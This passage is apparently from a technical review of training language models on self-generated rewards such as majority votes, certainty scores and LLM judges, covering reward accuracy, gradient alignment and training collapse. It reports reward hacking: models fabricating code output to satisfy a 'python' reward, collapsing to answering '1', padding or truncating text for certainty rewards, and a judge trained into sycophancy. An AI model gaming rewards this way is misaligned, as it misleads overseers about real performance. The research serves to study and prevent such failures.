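Six of the eight rewards are right, so reward accuracy is 75%. But the gold reward is the same for all eight completions and gives no update, while the vote gives an update that makes one wrong answer more likely at the expense of six others. The whole update is therefore error. It can't teach the model which answer is right, though it might still teach a useful habit, such as finishing within the length limit.

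The six correct rewards of 0 affect training only because they differ from the two incorrect rewards of 1. If one of the six completions given 0 had been right, reward accuracy would have been 62.5%. The gold reward would have given that completion an advantage of +0.875, but the vote would have given it −0.25, the same as the other five, which were wrong.

Dividing by the standard deviation increases the effect of a weak majority on the policy. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) shows that the advantage of a rewarded completion becomes $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, where $f$ is the share of the group that earns a reward. This is 1.73 when two of eight completions agree and 0.77 when five do. The advantages of the rewarded completions add up to 3.5 in the first case and 3.9 in the second. A two-vote majority therefore moves the policy almost as much as a five-vote majority, although it is much weaker evidence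 that the answer is correct.

Low reward accuracy is a clear warning because many completions are either rewarded for a shared wrong answer or get no reward for a correct one. High reward accuracy can come from correct labels, or from wrong labels when the answers are scattered. To tell these apart, a researcher can compare reward accuracy with the share of completions that are wrong, which is the accuracy of giving every completion a reward of 0, and separately report the share of rewards of 1 that are correct. Neither step shows whether the update as a whole helps. That requires comparing its gradient with the gradient from the gold reward.

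### How often the majority is wrong

Wrong majorities are common on hard questions. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) call a wrong answer that wins the vote "false-popular". Taking the majority among 16 completions, they find that the share of questions with a false-popular answer rises sharply with difficulty.

| Benchmark | Majority correct, per cent | Majority wrong, per cent |
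|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.0 | 35.0 |
| AMC | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 19.2 | 80.8 |

*Beyond Majority Voting* likewise reports that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks. Liao and colleagues therefore give extra votes to completions whose answers pass a check with a code interpreter.

A model can improve even when half the questions have wrong labels, and every model that Zuo and colleagues tested on AMC improved. One reason may be that correct labels tend to get more votes than wrong ones. In the AIME 2024 run, correct labels had an average vote share of about 29% and wrong ones about 9%, by the same rough arithmetic as before. Huang and colleagues had also found that vote share tracked accuracy closely on grade-school problems, though with a much larger model.

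The relation between vote share and label accuracy changes during training. At the start of the AIME 2024 run, labels were right 37% of the time but the average vote share was 16.6%, so the vote share underestimated accuracy. By the end of the failed AIME 2025 run, which used a different model, it overestimated accuracy by almost 100 percentage points. Once training has made every group of answers unanimous, the vote share can't distinguish right labels from wrong ones.

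Wang and colleagues, who separated wrong majorities from unlucky votes, sampled 32 completions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for each of the 83 AMC problems. Some groups were nearly unanimous, and others were split among many answers. The researchers use the vote share only to indicate whether another sample would give the same label. They also tracked the MATH-500 problems that the starting model's majority got right. After one training run, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90% of these and some that the original majority had got wrong, which shows that training can lose correct answers as well as gain them.

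There is less evidence from outside competition mathematics, and most of it concerns accuracy after training, not the accuracy of the labels. Liao and colleagues found that majority-vote training lowered accuracy on Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles in which each character always lies or always tells the truth. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of training changed five models' scores on GPQA-Diamond by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. On the multiple-choice maths questions in MMLU-Pro, it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 72.4% to 76.1% but lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's from 39.5% to 10.9%. These results fit the idea that votes help when the model is already right more often than not, but researchers would have to publish label accuracies for each subject to confirm it.

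### Why early agreement doesn't limit later damage

Label error limits how low a loss training can guarantee. For questions with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues prove that a model's true loss is at most the sum of three terms: its loss on the pseudo-labels, the expected share of wrong labels, and a sampling term. More training pairs shrink the sampling term but don't change the share of wrong labels. The guarantee covers only outputs from the policy whose sampled answers were used in the vote, so it must be established again after each update.

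Reward accuracy measured on the starting model's outputs depends on how often that model makes each error, and training changes those frequencies. If the model had converged to the initial majority answer on every question in the AIME 2024 run, reward accuracy would have fallen from 92% to 37% even with the same labels, because every reward is wrong when all the sampled answers match a wrong label.

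The danger is greater when a fixed judge overrates outputs that the starting model rarely produces. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case, using a judge that scores single outputs rather than agreement within a group. Let $h$ be the true reward, $j$ the judge's score and $\pi$ the starting model. As in the first section, training to the optimum multiplies the probability of each output $y$ under $\pi$ by $e^{\eta\, j(y)}$ and then rescales the results to sum to 1, where $\eta = 1/\beta$ is the strength of optimisation. The table applies this analysis to one good output and one bad one.

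| | Good output | Bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True reward | 0 | −1 |
| Judge's score | 0 | +1 |
| Probability after training with $\eta = 10$ | 0.004 | 0.996 |

The judge scores the bad output 1 point above the good one when it should score it 1 point below, so its error on the bad output is 2. The bad output appears 1% of the time, so the mean squared error is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04, and someone who checked 100 random outputs would have a 37% chance of never seeing it. Training multiplies the bad output's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the average true reward falls from −0.01 to almost −1.

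The bad output overtakes the good one at a strength of about 4.6. A strength of 10 corresponds to a KL coefficient of 0.1, a much stronger penalty than the 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used. However, real training usually stops well short of the optimum.

A majority vote would rarely reward this output, because an answer with a probability of 1% seldom wins. The main risk with voting is rewarding wrong answers that the model already gives often. The analysis also requires each output to have a fixed score, but a vote-based reward changes with the policy. The analysis therefore applies most directly to open-ended tasks where a fixed judge or rubric scores each answer.

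### A bound on the damage

Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that experts can label a small number of outputs before training. The developer uses these labels to correct the judge, for example by rewriting its rubric, and then trains on the corrected reward $r$. The researchers score any model $\mu$ by $J(\mu)$, its average true reward minus the usual KL penalty with coefficient $1/\eta$.

The *regret* is the gap between the model trained on the true reward, $\pi_h$, and the model trained on the corrected one, $\pi_r$. If $\rho$ is the distribution from which the developer draws outputs for the experts, then

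$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_r) \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{2}\,\left(\max_{0\le t\le 1}\,\max_y \frac{\pi_{r_t}(y)}{\rho(y)}\right)\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(h - r), \qquad r_t = (1-t)\,r + t\,h.$$

The regret is at most half the optimisation strength, times a coverage factor, times the variance of the remaining error on the distribution the experts sampled. A constant error doesn't affect the variance or the trained model, because it shifts every score by the same amount. The *coverage factor* is the largest ratio of an output's probability under a model to the probability that the experts would see that output. The maximum is taken over all outputs and over $\pi_r$, $\pi_h$ and the models trained on mixtures of the two rewards.

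In the two-output example, if the labels come from the starting model and the judge remains uncorrected, the error variance is 0.0396, but the trained model produces the bad output about 100 times as often as the starting model did. The bound on regret is therefore 5 × 99.6 × 0.0396 = 19.7. This is loose, since the actual regret is 1.45, but it reflects the problem that the small variance was measured on the starting model's output distribution, which differs greatly from the trained model's.

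### Choosing outputs for experts to label

The developer can't compute the coverage factor, because it depends on the true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead consider a set $\mathcal{F}$ of rewards close to the judge's and choose the $\rho$ that minimises the worst case over that set. The answer is the *envelope distribution*:

$$\rho^*(y) \propto \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \pi_f(y).$$

The envelope samples each output in proportion to the highest probability that training on any reward in the set could give it. In the example, if the set allows errors as large as the judge's, training could make either output almost certain. The envelope therefore gives each output a probability of about one half, and the experts see the bad output in about half of the samples instead of 1 in 100.

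To sample from the envelope, the developer first trains a model against the uncorrected judge, then draws outputs from that model and keeps the less probable ones more often. Labelling that model's outputs without this adjustment is simpler, but the researchers found the adjustment necessary when a judge overrates several bad outputs by different amounts. The method assumes the true reward is close to the judge's, and the researchers acknowledge that a developer usually can't verify this.

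The example also extends to $K$ bad outputs with a combined probability of $\epsilon$, where each label corrects the score of only one output. Finding all the bad outputs takes on the order of $(K/\epsilon)\log K$ labels when outputs are sampled from the starting model, and $K \log K$ when they are sampled from the envelope. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, sampling from the starting model takes about 100 times as many labels. No other way of choosing outputs improves on the envelope's rate.

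### Clinical notes and sycophancy

In the first language-model experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored each note for completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for physicians, rating each note's acceptability from 0 to 1 and flagging fabricated findings. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's rubric based on only eight labelled notes. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with DPO on the revised judge's preferences. The table shows averages over three runs after 128 updates.

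| | Untrained | Labelled notes from the starting model | Labelled notes from the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs, per cent | 1.6 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| Acceptability | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

Both kinds of training raised the original judge's completeness score, so a developer who tracked only that score would have considered both successful. The envelope version was more acceptable than the other trained version by 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150), but barely more acceptable than the untrained model. This suggests that better-chosen labels mainly kept training from making answers less acceptable, though the acceptability ratings came from a language model instead of a physician.

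The second experiment concerned *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. After a user said they believed a wrong answer to a trivia question, Qwen3.8-27B had to choose between that answer and the correct one. It chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time before optimisation. The judge was the same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user. Optimising against this judge with $\eta = 4$ raised the error rate to 37.7%.

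Correcting the judge with 256 labels on answers drawn from the starting model left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to correct answers, which the judge did not overrate. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope, the error rate fell to 2.1%, and about half of those labels went to wrong answers. Labelling all 116 answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the starting model. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the optimised model exactly instead of training it, and they built the fault into the judge themselves. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of choosing which outputs to label, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary judges have such faults.

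## Whether the substitute moves the model in the right direction

Reward accuracy counts errors one completion at a time, but training combines the effects of thousands of completions into one change to the model's parameters. Errors accumulate in that sum if they push the parameters in the same direction, and largely cancel if they push in different directions. To measure which happens with majority votes, Wilson and colleagues computed the update that the votes produce and the update that gold rewards would have produced from the same completions.

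### Two updates from one set of completions

For a batch of $B$ prompts with $n$ completions each, the GRPO update points in the direction

$$G(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_i).$$

The reward affects only the advantages $A_{ij}$, so Wilson and colleagues computed the gradient of each completion once and reweighted those gradients to get the update for each reward they tested. A full gradient has billions of entries, so they compressed each one to 65,536 numbers, which changed the angles between updates very little.

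The comparison used the *cosine* between the update from majority-vote rewards and the update from answer-key rewards. The cosine is 1 when the two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. When the majority answer to a prompt is right, the vote and the answer key give identical rewards, so the prompt contributes equally to both updates. The updates therefore differ only because of prompts with a wrong majority.

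The main analysis uses only prompts with both right and wrong completions, since the others add nothing to the gold update.

### Why a cosine of 1 is the wrong benchmark

Most of what a prompt contributes to an update is specific to that prompt, so two gold updates computed from different prompts point in noticeably different directions, even though both use perfect rewards. Suppose each update consists of a shared part of length 1 and unrelated noise of length 1. Each then has length $\sqrt{2}$, and the cosine between them is 1/2.

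Wilson and colleagues split the prompts at random into two halves and computed three cosines across the split:

- $Y$, between the gold update on one half and the gold update on the other
- $X$, between the majority-vote update on one half and the gold update on the other
- $Z$, between the two majority-vote updates.

$Y$ is the ceiling for $X$. If $X$ is about as high as $Y$, the update from votes matches a gold-reward update about as closely as two gold-reward updates match each other. Using different halves of the prompts also keeps the two updates from looking similar just because they share prompts.

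A reward can fall short of the ceiling because its update is noisier, even if it points the right way on average. If the vote's noise in the example had length 1.5 instead of 1, $X$ would be 0.39, below the ceiling of 0.5. A standard correction for measurement noise removes this effect:

$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}.$$

Here $Z$ is 0.31, so $c_\infty = 0.39/\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.31} = 1$, which is correct because the shared parts are parallel. The corrected cosine estimates how well the two updates would agree in a very large batch. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1, though a true cosine never exceeds 1.

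| Model | Prompts | Gold with gold | Vote with gold | Noise-corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 164 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 636 | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 151 | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 247 | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 208 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

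All five corrected cosines are 1 within error, but the intervals allow some difference in direction. The lower limit for Qwen3-1.7B-Base is 0.988, which corresponds to an angle of 9 degrees, and the lower limit for the smaller Llama model is 0.921, or 23 degrees. Including Llama models matters because Qwen2.5 models can improve on familiar benchmarks even with random rewards.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

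A reward can differ from gold by moving the model too little in the right direction, or by also moving it somewhere else. Wilson and colleagues separate these by writing the majority-vote update as

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp,$$

where $E_\perp$ is at right angles to the gold update. The coefficient $\beta$ is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the gold update that the vote fails to deliver. The *misdirection* $R_\perp = \|E_\perp\|/\|G_{\text{gold}}\|$ is the length of the sideways part relative to the gold update. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, so only misdirection changes where the model is heading.

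At the start of training, Qwen3-4B-Base had a shrinkage of −0.055, so the vote moved it slightly further in the gold direction than gold rewards did. Its misdirection was 0.43, and together these put the vote and gold updates 22 degrees apart. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the shrinkage was 0.02, the misdirection 0.24 and the angle 14 degrees. Misdirection also halved when measured on the same prompts both times, so the improvement didn't come from easier prompts.

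Whether misdirection survives in a large batch depends on how vectors add. If $B$ vectors have a typical length $s$ and an average alignment $\rho$ (roughly the mean cosine between pairs), the squared length of their sum is

$$B s^2\,\bigl(1 + (B-1)\rho\bigr).$$

If the vectors share no direction, $\rho = 0$ and the length of their sum grows with the square root of the batch size $B$, like a random walk. If they have even a small positive alignment, the length grows roughly in proportion to $B$ once $B$ passes about $1/\rho$.

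Applying this to both the errors and the gold gradients gives the paper's main proposition. Let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts have wrong labels, let $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ be the typical length and alignment of the sideways errors on those prompts, and let $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ be the same for the gold gradients. Then

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

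As the batch grows, misdirection falls towards zero if the errors share no direction, however many labels are wrong. If the errors do share a direction, misdirection levels off at $\varepsilon (s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$.

Suppose 30% of labels are wrong, each error and each gold gradient has length 1, and the gold alignment is 0.022. In a batch of 256, the sum of the gold gradients has length about 41. If the roughly 77 errors have zero alignment, their sum has length 8.8, so misdirection is 8.8/41 = 0.21. If their alignment is 0.042, their sum has length 17.9, and misdirection is 0.44.

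| Prompts in the batch | Misdirection, errors share no direction | Misdirection, error alignment of 0.042 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

The two kinds of error look almost the same at 16 prompts and can be told apart only with a larger batch. The table illustrates the formula rather than one real run, because it combines the gold alignment for Qwen3-4B-Base with 0.042, which comes from errors the researchers deliberately introduced for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

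In the real majority-vote updates for Qwen3-4B-Base, errors had almost no shared direction. At the start of training, gold gradients had an alignment of 0.022 on prompts where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 on prompts where it was wrong. The vote's errors had alignments of 0.0004 and 0.0002 respectively, about the same as for a random reward, and they stayed at that level after 10 and 20 steps. The gold direction starts to dominate at around 40 to 50 prompts, and training used 256.

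### Random errors and errors with a pattern

The proposition implies that a reward with many scattered errors should steer the model better than one with fewer errors that follow a rule. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the gold rewards for the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base completions in two ways. In the first, they flipped each reward at random with a fixed probability. In the second, they flipped the same share by rule, taking the reward from the longest correct completions and giving it to the shortest wrong ones.

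With random flips at a probability of 20%, a correct completion receives a reward of 0.8 on average and a wrong one receives 0.2. The gap between them falls from 1 to 0.6, so the expected update points the same way as the gold update but is 60% as long. If the flips depend on length instead, every prompt pushes the model towards short answers, and these pushes add up.

| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold, per cent | Alignment of errors, thousandths | Noise-corrected cosine |
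|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, 20% flipped at random | 20.4 | 1.2 | 1.011 |
| Gold, 20% flipped by length | 20.4 | 42.8 | 0.287 |
| Gold, 30% flipped by length | 31.4 | 42.0 | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 0.3 | 0.997 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3 | 1.6 | 0.975 |
| Match with one completion chosen at random | 18.9 | 6.3 | 0.961 |
| Learned reward model | – | 54.3 | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty | – | 48.5 | 0.902 |
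| Self-certainty, controlling for length | – | 41.6 | 0.969 |
| Response length | – | 14.2 | −0.415 |

Flipping rewards at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same number by answer length turned it 73 degrees away from the gold update. Flipping only 10% by length lowered the cosine with the gold update to 0.773. The vote weighted by self-certainty had a cosine of 0.975, even though it was wrong more than twice as often.

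Misdirection alone can't explain the negative cosines. The cosine turns negative only when $\beta$ exceeds 1, so in those cases the shared errors had also reversed the gold update's own component.

Rewarding an answer for matching one randomly chosen completion gives the same expected reward as using its vote share, because its chance of being matched is its share of the group. The vote-share reward has a cosine of 0.961 with gold (95% interval 0.942 to 0.989), which suggests that it follows gold slightly less well than the majority reward does. Wilson and colleagues explain that the vote-share reward favours frequent answers on every prompt, while the majority reward differs from gold only where the majority is wrong.

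Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. With length controlled, its cosine with gold was at least 0.94 on the Qwen models but between 0.76 and 0.79 on the two Llama models. The Llama models were also the ones already trained to follow instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model family from the effect of that training.

How much a reward's update differs from the gold update depends on the size and direction of the shared error, as well as on how closely the errors align. The learned reward model had the most closely aligned errors in the table, but its update still had a cosine of 0.982 with gold, probably because its errors were small compared with the part of the update that agreed with gold.

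Full training runs lead to a similar conclusion. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base to add and subtract decimals, using a correct checker to which they added errors. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the checker also accepted any completion containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled below its normal level, because the model could earn the reward without getting the answer right. When the extra accepted word was "python" instead, the models learned to write code they couldn't run and make up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Both rules applied to every prompt, but only the "python" rule rewarded a habit that interfered with solving the problem.

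Random errors aren't always harmless. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one experiment it describes, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. The calculation above covers only the average direction of the update, but flips also shorten the update and add noise to it.

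### How a wrong majority gets repaired

If errors cancel, the output for a prompt with a wrong label should change mostly because of the other prompts in its batch. Wilson and colleagues checked this by measuring how much of the change in a prompt's output came from that prompt's own gradient. The share was 0.09% to 0.38% for the two Qwen3 models, with 64 to 128 prompts per batch, and 0.83% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 64. These figures understate the prompt's influence because the measure grows with the square of the step. Taking square roots gives a share of roughly 3% to 9% of the effective step, which is still small.

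In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts that had at least one correct completion. By a first-order estimate, the majority-vote update still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of these prompts. The average cosine between the update and each prompt's own gold gradient came mostly from the other prompts in the batch, which contributed +0.075, almost the same as they would have with gold labels (+0.074). The prompt's own wrong label contributed +0.007.

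The same effect shows up on problems the model never trained on. Before training, the majority among 64 completions was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66 (19.7%) and wrong on 3 of the 68 it had previously gotten right. When one model's completions were split into two sets of 32, the majority changed from wrong to right between the sets in only 7.3% of cases, so sampling luck explains at most part of the improvement. Only one of the 134 problems appeared word for word in the training set, and two more were close matches.

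This is compatible with the theorem that training on majority votes sharpens the model's answers to each prompt towards the initial majority answer, because the theorem assumes that the majority never changes. In He and colleagues' experiments on single problems, each update came only from that problem's gradient. In a large batch, gradients from other prompts can make a correct runner-up more likely than the wrong majority answer. The next vote then selects the correct answer, and training starts to reinforce it.

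Most of the gain in Wilson and colleagues' run came from sharpening. On all of MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single completions by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for gold rewards. It raised the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 completions by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for gold rewards.

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority-vote labels that were nearly all wrong, using only 32 problems selected because more than 40% of 64 completions agreed on a wrong answer. After 100 steps no label was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. They suggest that such a small training set changes the model only locally, which would explain why the training did no harm but not why accuracy improved.

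Wilson and colleagues' measurements offer a possible reason. On prompts with a wrong majority, the vote's errors had almost no shared direction, so the gold direction was most of what those prompts' updates had in common. The same seems to hold even when none of the 16 completions is right. The main analysis excluded those groups, but the researchers included them in a separate check. Their figures imply that this raised the component of the majority-vote update along the gold direction from about 1.06 to 1.44 times the gold update's length. Misdirection also grew, from 0.43 to 0.75, while the noise-corrected cosine stayed close to 1, at 0.985.

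Votes among wrong answers can't reveal the right one, so this common direction must include more general habits. One is probably giving an answer that the software can extract. At the start of training, a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's completions had no such answer. These completions earn 0 from both the vote and the answer key, so both updates teach the model to finish and present an answer. Some of the close agreement between the two updates may therefore come from formatting, which the gradient comparison doesn't separate from better reasoning.

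Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, found transfer between prompts when labels were supplied. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems, half of which had wrong labels, and tracked whether the model's majority answer was actually correct. Early in training, this accuracy rose about as fast on the wrongly labelled problems as on the others, but it later fell behind. They attribute the early rise to updates from correctly labelled problems, which change the same parameters. But their theorem assumes that the correct answer starts out more probable than the wrong label, so it doesn't cover cases where training would have to correct a majority answer that starts out wrong.

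### From one update to a whole run

Training with majority votes raised accuracy less than training with gold rewards, which might not be expected if every majority-vote update points the same way as the gold update. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 completions on MATH-500 had risen from 0.747 to 0.772 with votes and to 0.845 with gold rewards. Wilson and colleagues had already seen a gap on the hardest problems after 10 steps, when the averages over two runs were 0.541 with votes and 0.590 with gold rewards. Runs with the same reward differed by no more than 0.010. Doubling the batch to 512 prompts did not clearly narrow the gap, which would be expected if the errors within each batch had already mostly cancelled out.

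Errors could instead build up from step to step. Across steps 3 to 11, the average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold updates. Doubling the number of steps multiplied the total error by about 1.51. Randomly reversing the sign of each step's error, which removes any consistent direction, lowered that factor to 1.45, so the errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk.

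This drift alone seems too small to explain gold training's lead. If the alignments between steps stayed at 0.030 and 0.400, the accumulated error would settle at roughly a tenth of the accumulated gold signal. But the alignment could rise later. The measurements cover nine steps of a 26-step run and stop well before the point where longer training on votes often collapses.

The comparison also has limits within that period. At step 10, even two gold updates had a cosine of only 0.265 across the split, and misdirection rose to 0.62. A second run showed the same dip, which Wilson and colleagues can't explain. They trained only Qwen3-4B-Base, so they measured the other four models at only one point, before training. They also compared raw gradients, but the optimiser rescales each parameter's gradient before applying it, which could change the angle between the updates.

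The labels have to come from the current model for the updates to stay close to the gold update. When the researchers relabelled the step-20 completions with the starting model's majority answers, the labels were almost as accurate as the current model's (right on 33% of prompts, compared with 35%), but the update delivered only 63% of the gold component, compared with 98% for current labels. This supports TTRL's practice of taking a new vote at every step.

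Training repeatedly on a small set of questions, as TTRL does with AIME 2024, is a harder case than the one Wilson and colleagues studied. Their run used fewer than 7,000 of 29,000 available problems, so it did not need to repeat any. A batch drawn from AIME's 30 questions is too small for errors to cancel well, and a question whose majority answer is wrong can push the model in the same direction on every pass.

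Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems during this kind of training. Across three models, they classed 21.6% of problems as degraded and only 0.7% as learned. The gap is partly due to the criteria, because a problem had to go from unsolved to solved to count as learned but only had to lose accuracy to count as degraded. The damage also varied greatly by model. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems degraded for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of them reliably. Still, the Llama result shows that transfer from other prompts doesn't always outweigh the effect of a wrong label.

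Labels taken from a model's own mistakes can also do lasting harm when they come from outside the voting loop. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's wrong ones. Compared with training on correct answers, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. A method that corrects for random errors did not help, even when the researchers gave it the true error rate.

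Errors that start out unrelated can also become correlated. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model this by giving each answer a bias that is shared across all prompts. If "1" wins a few votes by mistake, training on those votes raises its bias, which helps it win on other prompts. The wrong labels then favour the same answer, so their errors no longer cancel. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes, it ended up answering "1" to nearly every question.

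## How training on agreement fails

Like Ye and colleagues' model, the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended up giving a single answer to everything when Shafayat and colleagues trained it on majority votes, a method they call *self-rewarded training*. For the first few hundred steps it improved about as fast as a model trained on true answers, but after 1,200 steps it answered "1" to every problem. Researchers call it *collapse* when the reward stays high or rises while true accuracy falls sharply.

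### From early gains to a constant answer

At each step, the software sampled 32 completions for each of 16 problems. It counted only completions with a readable answer in the vote and left problems with no readable answers out of the update, so a blank could not win the vote. Shafayat and colleagues trained separately on three sets of maths problems and measured average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

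| Training set | Problems | Compared with training on true answers | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,000 | Matched its best accuracy | Collapsed after more than two passes |
| AIME 1983–2023 | 919 | Matched its best accuracy | No collapse in ten passes |
| DAPO (mostly competition problems) | 17,398 | Reached 75% of its final accuracy | Peaked at 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed |

On all three sets, the model's accuracy peaked at about double its starting value. The DAPO run peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before it had seen the whole set once. The MATH run lasted at least 1,500 steps, at 750 steps per pass. The AIME run made ten passes in only about 570 steps, so it ended around the point where the DAPO run began to fail. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that models collapse sooner on hard problems because agreeing is then much easier to learn than solving. Qwen3-14B-Base,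 a larger model, also collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH.

In the DAPO run, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped just as accuracy fell. The KL penalty was on throughout, but its coefficient was only 0.001, so the penalty for this change was small. The model had converged on one of the constant-answer policies that maximise the reward, and its completions were now a few random-looking fragments followed by "1". A developer who tracked only the randomness of the tokens would have missed the loss of variety in the answers, because the text had become more random.

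A collapsed model can also keep its reasoning. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority votes. At step 846, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a rotating wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. In this case, collapse had damaged the model's reporting of answers more than its ability to find them. Both completions earned the full reward because every other completion also answered 0 and the vote compares only final answers.

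### Decline, shortening and repetition

He et al. compared majority voting with four certainty rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 DAPO problems, with 64 problems per step and eight completions per problem, and tuned the settings for each reward separately. One pass through the data took about 270 steps.

| Reward | Type | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement | Gradual decline |
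| Self-certainty (distance of next-token probabilities from uniform) | Certainty | Gradual decline |
| Probability of the whole completion | Certainty | Very short completions |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | Certainty | Repetition |
| Low average next-token entropy | Certainty | Repetition |

Majority voting and self-certainty maintained the highest accuracy and did not collapse within the first pass. Only certainty rewards caused shortening and repetition, because of how they are calculated. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token completion has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token one has 0.00003. Rewarding the probability of the whole completion therefore favours short completions, even when the reasoning is unfinished.

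Averaging log-probability over tokens removes that bias but rewards padding. Suppose a 100-token completion has an average log-probability of −0.22, and the model then repeats a phrase for another 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. The average rises to −0.06, although the extra text adds nothing. A majority vote depends only on the final answer, so neither shortening nor padding a completion directly raises the reward.

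The same certainty reward can fail differently on another task. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems using four certainty rewards, all averaged over tokens, and compared them with rewards from real test cases. They left out voting because two correct programs can look entirely different, and it is hard to tell whether they are equivalent without running them.

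Completions in code averaged about 7,300 tokens at step 10. By step 100, the average had fallen to between 731 and 1,049 tokens with the certainty rewards, compared with about 5,300 with real tests. The certainty rewards also raised the repetition ratio from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030. In maths, the same rewards had caused padding. Longer runs in code with the same default settings also ended in long completions for three of the four rewards, at 8,000 tokens or more against a limit of 8,192. A model can raise its average certainty either by cutting the uncertain parts of its reasoning or by adding predictable text around them.

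Early accuracy was a poor predictor of this. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, training with the token-entropy reward reached 16.6% at step 30, above the 15.4% that training with real tests reached at step 100, but then declined. Self-certainty, one of the two most stable rewards in He and colleagues' maths experiments, fell to 9.3% by step 200, the lowest of the four.

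### Settings that change the timing

He and colleagues varied one setting at a time to see whether better tuning could prevent collapse under majority voting.

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Eight completions per problem (default) | No collapse in one pass |
| 16 completions | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 32 completions | Collapse within 180 steps |
| One problem per update instead of 64 | Collapse within 20 steps |
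| KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 | Delay of about 40 steps, with less stable training |
| Sampling temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 instead of 1.0 | Less stable labels |
| Sampling temperature of 1.2 | Stable for longer, but with a lower peak |

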